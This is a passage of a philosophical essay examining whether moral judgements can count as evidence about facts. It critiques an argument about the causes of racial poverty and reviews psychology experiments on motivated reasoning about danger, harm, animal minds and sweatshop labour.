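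- **Moral claim:** It is unjust that some mostly non-white communities in the United States are persistently poorer, and have less social mobility, than mostly white ones.
- **First bridging claim:** If this inequality is unjust, the best available explanation of why it is unjust includes the fact that members of some poor communities are not responsible for their poverty.
- **Second bridging claim:** If the hypothesis is true of a community, its members are at least partly responsible for their poverty.

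Even if surveys show that people in poor communities tend to work and spend differently, this does not establish whether their habits cause their poverty or their poverty causes their habits. Diggin argues that when the usual evidence cannot settle the question, it can be rational to keep the moral claim and become less confident of the hypothesis. He accepts that other responses may be rational too, and he does not think that moral claims could be strong evidence in physics or chemistry, because we know too little about how moral truths vary with such facts.

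The four claims are not quite inconsistent, because the hypothesis is about what typically happens, and the communities whose members are not responsible could be exceptions. We can make the claims inconsistent by restating them so that all four are about the same communities. Words like "unwisely" also make the hypothesis partly moral, but we can replace them with factual descriptions of working hours, savings and welfare payments.

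The argument then has the same form as the argument that fish feel no severe pain because it is permissible to eat them. Many readers will like its conclusion better, but that should not affect how we judge it. We need to know why someone thinks the inequality is unjust.

One likely reason is that they believe discrimination caused it, for example because banks refused loans to black families and employers refused them jobs. In that case, the moral claim already assumes a view of the causes. Their evidence of discrimination may be excellent and may count heavily against the hypothesis, but the judgement of injustice adds nothing to that evidence.

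Someone else might think the inequality unjust whatever caused it, perhaps because no child should have worse prospects than another because of race. This judgement assumes nothing about the causes, but it gives us no reason to accept the first bridging claim, since a child's poverty can be unjust even if the parents' habits caused it. The second bridging claim is also doubtful. People may have acquired their habits because earlier generations were shut out of good jobs, and may not be to blame for those habits. Diggin admits that both claims are open to challenge.

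He could avoid this dilemma by relying on testimony, including from people who have lived in poverty. A sociologist with no view of the causes might learn from their judgement, as Diggin learned about the cake from Emily.

How much the sociologist can learn from people's moral judgements depends on how they would have judged if the causes had been different. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that most people in a poor community would call their poverty unjust if discrimination were the main cause, and a 60 per cent chance if their own habits were. If the sociologist initially thought the two explanations equally likely, this judgement should lower the probability of the culture of poverty hypothesis only from 50 to 40 per cent. Suppose the same people also report that banks refused loans to neighbours with good credit records, and that such reports are nine times as likely if discrimination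 is the main cause. On their own, these reports would lower the probability from 50 to 10 per cent. The sociologist would therefore learn more by asking people what happened to them than by asking whether it was unjust.

Testimony can also support the other side. Someone raised among people who thought the inequality fair could use the same reasoning to become more confident in the hypothesis. Diggin would presumably answer that this community was a less reliable source. But we can hardly show which community is more reliable without investigating what causes the poverty, which is the question the moral claim was supposed to help answer.

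### Bad science and bad reasoning

Diggin considers an objection based on how scientists behave, using two imagined cases. In one, someone at a conference admits that a theory has strong statistical support, but rejects it because it conflicts with a moral belief. In the other, the head of a research project tells the team not to investigate whether something is happening, because their moral beliefs already show that it is. Diggin agrees that both would be doing bad science, but replies that "bad science need not be bad epistemology". Scientists work together, so they often have to rely on evidence that their colleagues can examine and would accept as evidence. A scientist may have good reason to believe something and still be wrong to offer that reason at a conference.

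The distinction is sound. A historian whose grandfather confessed to taking a bribe may be right to believe him, but may have nothing she can properly cite in a journal. Whether the speaker at the conference reasoned well still depends on whether she had grounds for her moral belief that did not already assume the theory was false. If her grounds were what people in poor communities had told her about banks and employers, she could report that to the conference, and her colleagues could weigh it against the statistics without sharing her view of justice.

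## Experiments on how moral judgement changes factual belief

People may unknowingly treat moral judgements as evidence about the world, even if such judgements are rarely good evidence. Psychologists have tested for this by changing a morally important detail in a story or argument and then asking participants about the facts.

A change in the answers can mean several things. Suppose a friend persuades the shopper that buying cheap shirts is fine, and the shopper then gives a lower estimate of the chance that prisoners picked the cotton. He may really think it less likely now. He may think it just as likely as before but give a lower number to show that he approves of the purchase. Or he may have made a sensible inference, if his friend knows the cotton trade and would not have defended the purchase if prisoners were likely to have picked the cotton. An experiment has to rule out the last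 two explanations to show that people mistake a moral verdict for evidence.

### Is it wrong, or does it not work?

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, argue that people often resolve a moral conflict by changing their beliefs about an act's consequences to match their view of the act itself. In one experiment, participants read an argument that capital punishment is wrong whatever its consequences. Afterwards they were less likely to believe that it deters crime, although someone can accept that argument and still believe in deterrence.

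This design is unusually direct because it changes the moral argument and leaves the evidence about deterrence alone. Participants had little reason to infer from the writer's opposition to capital punishment that the writer doubts it works, because the writer insists that the consequences don't matter and may even seem to concede that they are good. It is harder to rule out that participants who had just turned against capital punishment were reluctant to tick an answer that its supporters use.

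Liu and Ditto also found a strong correlation between people's views of an act's inherent morality and the consequences they expected from it. Their studies ranged from versions of the trolley problem, where killing one person would save several, to disputes such as stem cell research. In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe people as shaping their factual beliefs to fit their moral intuitions. But expecting an act to do harm may also make people more likely to call it wrong, even when they are asked to set the consequences aside.

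Correlations between politics and factual belief are harder still to interpret. The legal scholars Dan Kahan and Donald Braman have argued that people's cultural values shape their beliefs about risks and policies. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What is right is right*, suggest that American conservatives and liberals could come to disagree about facts when an issue takes on moral significance, people construct factual-looking justifications for their moral verdicts, and the people around them reinforce the result. This may well happen, but conservatives and liberals also read different newspapers and trust different experts, so they could hold different factual beliefs without inferring any of them from a moral verdict. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Motivated consequentialist reasoning* describes Liu and Ditto's results as consistent with the research on ideology, but notes that they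 designed their studies for a more specific purpose.

### A baby asleep in a parked car

In *No Child Left Alone*, Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka (2016) gave people stories about a child left alone, varied the reason for the parent's absence, and asked how much danger the child was in. Macmillan Learning's *I'm Morally Outraged, Therefore That Child Is in Danger!* reproduces two of the stories. In both, ten-month-old Olivia sleeps for about 45 minutes, buckled into her seat in a locked car in a cool underground garage. In one, her mother Sandy goes to pay for the parking, and a car knocks her unconscious on her way back. In the other, Sandy goes into the gym to meet her best friend's husband, with whom she is having an affair. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated the danger to Olivia at an average of 5.47 in the accident story and 8.28 in the affair story.

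In other versions, the parent left to work, volunteer for a charity or relax, and the ratings fell in between. The pattern mostly held for fathers too, although participants thought a child was in less danger when a father went to work than when a mother did.

Sensible reasoning does not explain the difference. If anything, Olivia is in more danger after the accident, because her mother is unconscious and nobody else knows Olivia is in the car. As Thomas and colleagues point out, parents who leave a child on purpose can take precautions first. The car is locked and Olivia is buckled in either way, and the affair story adds that Sandy normally leaves her with her grandmother, so readers have little reason to infer from the affair that Sandy is careless in general.

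Participants may still have used the danger scale to condemn the mother. Its numbers did not stand for probabilities. According to Bet On It's *Helicopter Parenting and Moral Causation*, a blog post that quotes the paper at length, the average rating across all the stories was 6.99 and the most common rating was 10. Someone who rates the danger to a baby asleep in a cool garage as 10 can hardly mean that the baby is almost certain to come to harm.

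Thomas and colleagues tested this in another experiment by also asking whether the mother had done something wrong. They expected that people who could express their disapproval separately would give less biased estimates of the danger, but the reason for leaving affected the estimates even more. So participants were not inflating the danger just because they had no other way to express disapproval. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the moral question may have drawn attention to the mother's conduct. Some people may also have wanted their two answers to agree.

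Thomas and colleagues conclude that people think leaving children alone is dangerous and therefore immoral, and "also think it is immoral and therefore dangerous". They suggest that this has created a feedback loop in the United States, in which exaggerated fears produce a norm against leaving children alone, people who condemn parents for breaking it exaggerate the danger further, and the norm grows stricter. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* describes a similar loop in moral judgement generally, in which acts that seem harmful come to seem wrong and acts that seem wrong come to seem harmful. The stories about Olivia test only the step from "wrong" to "dangerous", and only over a few minutes, whereas a social norm takes years to form.

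### Adding up the damage

Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, found in a series of studies that people judged the same harm to be greater when someone had caused it on purpose. In the first study, described in Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, 80 participants read a story about a company boss. Elsewhere in the series, participants added up a list of figures for the damage. This task had a correct answer, which made it easier to tell whether people had made a mistake or were just expressing disapproval. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, they wrote the total in one space and the punitive damages they thought appropriate in another. They still overestimated the total when they believed the harm was intentional. The bias also persisted when Ames and Fiske offered people money for accuracy.

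These results make it unlikely that people were only expressing disapproval. But their estimates may have been partly reasonable, because people who set out to do damage probably do more of it, on average, than people who do it by accident. Someone who had half forgotten the figures might sensibly guess a higher total for deliberate damage, and a reward for accuracy would not discourage this.

Ames and Fiske prefer the explanation that people magnify a harm because they want to blame someone for it. In their data, the desire to blame statistically accounted for the whole effect of intention. But people who thought the damage was greater would presumably also want to blame the culprit more, so this result does not show which came first. Researchers had usually inferred the desire to blame from participants' other answers, such as how blameworthy they thought the culprit was. In a later paper,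 *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, Ames and Fiske measured it directly, using methods adapted from animal research.

Legal training does not seem to remove the effect. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and a comparison group rated how harmful various actions were on a scale from 1 to 9. All three groups gave higher ratings when the harm was intentional, even though the researchers had matched the range of harms. Intention accounted for roughly half of the relevant variation in the ratings (η² = 0.51). Judges and attorneys rated accidental harms lower than the comparison group did, but rated intentional harms about the same, so the gap was wider among the experts. These ratings are weaker evidence of a factual mistake than the sums are, because a judge who is asked how harmful an action was may rate a deliberate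 act higher partly because it was deliberate, without thinking that the victim lost more.

Moral judgement may also affect whether people think an act was intentional. In some controversial experiments, participants said that someone had caused a bad side effect intentionally, even though the person apparently had no desire to cause it. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (Guglielmo and Malle, 2010) reports six studies that challenge the view that blame distorts these judgements. Participants' answers are also hard to interpret because people may understand "intentional" differently. Some may call a harm intentional if the person foresaw it and did not care, while others may require that the person wanted it. Two participants could then give opposite answers while agreeing about the person's state of mind.

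### Animals on their way to slaughter

The participants in these experiments had nothing to gain from believing that Olivia was in danger. But people who eat meat have an obvious reason to hope that the argument that fish feel no severe pain is sound, and that cows feel none either.

In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues showed 66 meat-eating students a picture of a cow or a sheep and told them the animal would move to another paddock to graze. The students rated from 1 to 7 how much the animal had each of 15 mental capacities, such as pain, joy and planning. After an unrelated task, they rated the other animal, which they were told would go to an abattoir and be sold in supermarkets as meat. They rated its mental capacities slightly lower.

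Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated this study with 959 meat eaters. Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, ran two variations in which participants first chose a meat dish to cook during the next week. Most then saw a picture of a cow or pig being slaughtered, but one group in the second variation instead read about the slaughter and saw a picture of the animal in a field.

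| Study | Participants | Rating of grazing animal | Rating of animal for slaughter | Difference | Difference divided by spread of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues | 66 | 4.30 | 4.08 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 959 | 4.81 | 4.66 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, first study | 311 | 4.84 | 4.64 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study, picture of slaughter | 117 | 4.94 | 4.76 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
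| Tan and colleagues, second study, text only | 115 | 5.01 | 4.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The last column shows each difference divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, so that the studies can be compared. Jacobs and colleagues report a larger effect size, 0.30, because they divide by how much the difference varied from person to person. Their figure for the original study is 0.40. By either method, the replication confirmed the effect but found it to be smaller than in the original study.

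The effect is small. Meat eaters who read about an abattoir still think that cows have minds. A participant who lowered two of the 15 ratings by one point and left the rest unchanged would produce a difference of 0.13, nearly as large as the one that Jacobs and colleagues found.

The students in the original study and the participants in the replication always rated the grazing animal first, so they might have given lower ratings the second time for some unrelated reason. Tan and colleagues varied the order in their first study and found that it made no difference.

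The wording of the question may matter more. Bastian and colleagues asked how far "this animal" possessed capacities that included joy, happiness and pleasure. Some participants may have thought this was about the animal's present life, and they could reasonably think that a cow grazing with other cows has more joy than one on its way to an abattoir. But they should then also have rated the animal going to slaughter higher for fear and pain. In their second study, Tan and colleagues asked about "cows" or "pigs" in general, and the written description had almost no effect. This fits the suspicion that the wording affected the ratings, but the group was too small to rule out a modest effect of the description, and the picture of slaughter still lowered the ratings.

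Another experiment by Bastian and colleagues avoids both problems. They asked 120 students to rate a cow or a sheep and later to write an essay about how meat gets from the farm to the supermarket. Half expected to taste roast beef or lamb afterwards, the rest expected apples, and everyone wrote with the food in view. The students then rated the other animal. Ratings hardly changed among those expecting apples, from 4.40 to 4.38, but fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among those expecting meat. Since everyone had thought about the same facts, the difference seems to come from the prospect of eating meat. This is better evidence of self-serving belief than the original abattoir study, but Jacobs and colleagues did not try to replicate it.

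Bastian and colleagues think that people deny animals minds to relieve the discomfort of eating creatures they care about. Students who lowered their ratings more tended to report less negative feeling, though the correlation was weak (−0.19). Tan and colleagues found a similar link in their second study, but not a statistically significant one in their first.

Both teams also compared 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies. The more mind participants attributed to an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42 in the original and −0.45 in the replication). This could be because people deny minds to the animals they want to eat, or because they avoid eating animals that they think have minds. When Jacobs and colleagues compared people instead of animals, the correlation almost disappeared. Participants who attributed more mind to animals overall were barely less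 willing to eat them (−0.06).

The experiments changed how much these participants needed eating meat to be permissible, but did not require them to say that it was before rating an animal's mind. If that need shifted their beliefs, they were engaging in wishful thinking, as Jennifer did about her promotion, and may never have argued from a moral premise.

### A discount on sweatshop shoes

The same motive can affect what people believe about labour. Paharia, Vohs and Deshpandé (2013), in *Sweatshop labor is wrong unless the shoes are cute*, asked 137 adults to imagine owning Nike running shoes that retail for $175. Half imagined that they had got a 75 per cent discount and were extremely happy with the shoes, and half that they had got a 5 per cent discount and were satisfied. They all then imagined learning that sweatshop workers had made the shoes. People with the larger discount agreed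 more with economic justifications for sweatshops, with an average rating of 3.07 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.22 in the other group, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. They also said they would be more likely to buy the shoes again.

A discount on shoes is not evidence about economic development, so it is not a sensible reason to change one's factual beliefs about sweatshops. But it is unclear whether the discount did change those beliefs, because Paharia and colleagues averaged the answers to four statements, only two of which are factual. Those two say that sweatshops are the only realistic source of income for workers in poorer countries and that these countries could not develop without them. The other two say that using sweatshop labour is "okay" because it keeps products affordable or companies competitive. Someone could raise the average by changing only their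 moral view. Even the people with the large discount disagreed with the justifications on average, scoring below the scale's midpoint of 4.

In other experiments, students imagined a Caribbean holiday at a resort that might treat its staff badly. Among 120 students, those who imagined going themselves agreed with the justifications more than those who imagined only their friends going (4.09 against 3.09). When the story did not mention bad labour practices, there was no significant difference. In a further experiment with 216 students, some had to keep the number 7264281 in mind while they answered. This lowered agreement from 3.63 to 2.78 among those who imagined going themselves, but made no difference among those who imagined their friends going.

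Paharia and colleagues infer that justifying your own holiday takes mental effort. If so, some participants were probably making up a defence as they answered rather than reporting a settled belief about poor countries. They might come to believe the defence later, but to find out, researchers would have to ask them again after they had forgotten the imaginary holiday.

It may be easier to resist this kind of reasoning when we can compare products. In another experiment, 142 people read that Apple, Hewlett-Packard or both allowed their Chinese factories only low profit margins, which sometimes led the factories to impose long hours in unsafe conditions. The descriptions made Apple sound worse. People who read about only one company rated it about equally unethical whichever company it was, but those who read about both judged Apple more harshly. A small group who read the same descriptions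 without the companies' names rated the worse company more unethical even when they read about it alone. This suggests that Apple's popularity had protected it from harsher judgement, although the experiment measured moral judgements, not beliefs about the factories.

Unlike the shopper, Paharia's participants could not deny that the labour was bad, because that was part of the story they were given, so they had to find something to say in its favour. The shopper can deny that anyone forced the cotton pickers to work, or avoid finding out. Paharia and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Kristine Ehrich and Julie Irwin in which people used ethical information about products if they had it, but were less likely to ask for it. People who cared about the issue were especially reluctant to ask, perhaps because they had more to lose from a bad answer.

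### Do people think they should reason this way?

People may not be embarrassed to discover that their values have influenced their factual beliefs. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2020) reports three studies in which people also accepted moral reasons for believing things that the evidence does not support. For example, someone may think that you ought to believe in a friend's innocence when an impartial observer would conclude that the friend had committed a crime. Yet in a survey cited in the paper, 78 per cent agreed with statements such as that it was important to them to be able to justify their beliefs with rational arguments and evidence.

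Cusimano and Lombrozo identify two ways in which people let moral judgement affect what they believe. One is to require less evidence for a morally good belief than for a morally risky one. Suppose the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that your friend stole some money. A stranger might need a probability of only 60 per cent to believe he did it, while you think a friend should require 90 per cent. You and the stranger can then agree about the evidence but disagree about whether to believe he did it. This resembles the argument from inductive risk.

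People also sometimes treat the moral value of a belief as a reason in itself to hold it. You might admit that the evidence against your friend is more than sufficient and still think you ought to believe he is innocent. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) found that people apply this permissive standard to themselves too, and knowingly hold morally desirable beliefs that they think lack enough evidence.

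These findings may partly explain the danger ratings in the stories about children left alone. If underestimating a danger to a child seems much worse than overestimating it, people may give high ratings on weak evidence, which would fit the most common rating being 10. But this does not explain why participants thought Olivia was in more danger when her mother was having an affair than when her mother was unconscious.

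Treating a moral verdict as evidence is also different from believing something because it is good to believe it. You can give a friend the benefit of the doubt without thinking that your duty of loyalty makes him less likely to have stolen the money. But the shopper thinks he has learned something about the cotton.

He would not do much better by giving the shirt the benefit of the doubt. Anyone who thinks it worse to buy from people who use forced labour than to pass over a shirt made without it should expect him to have more evidence than usual before he decides that no forced labour went into the cotton.
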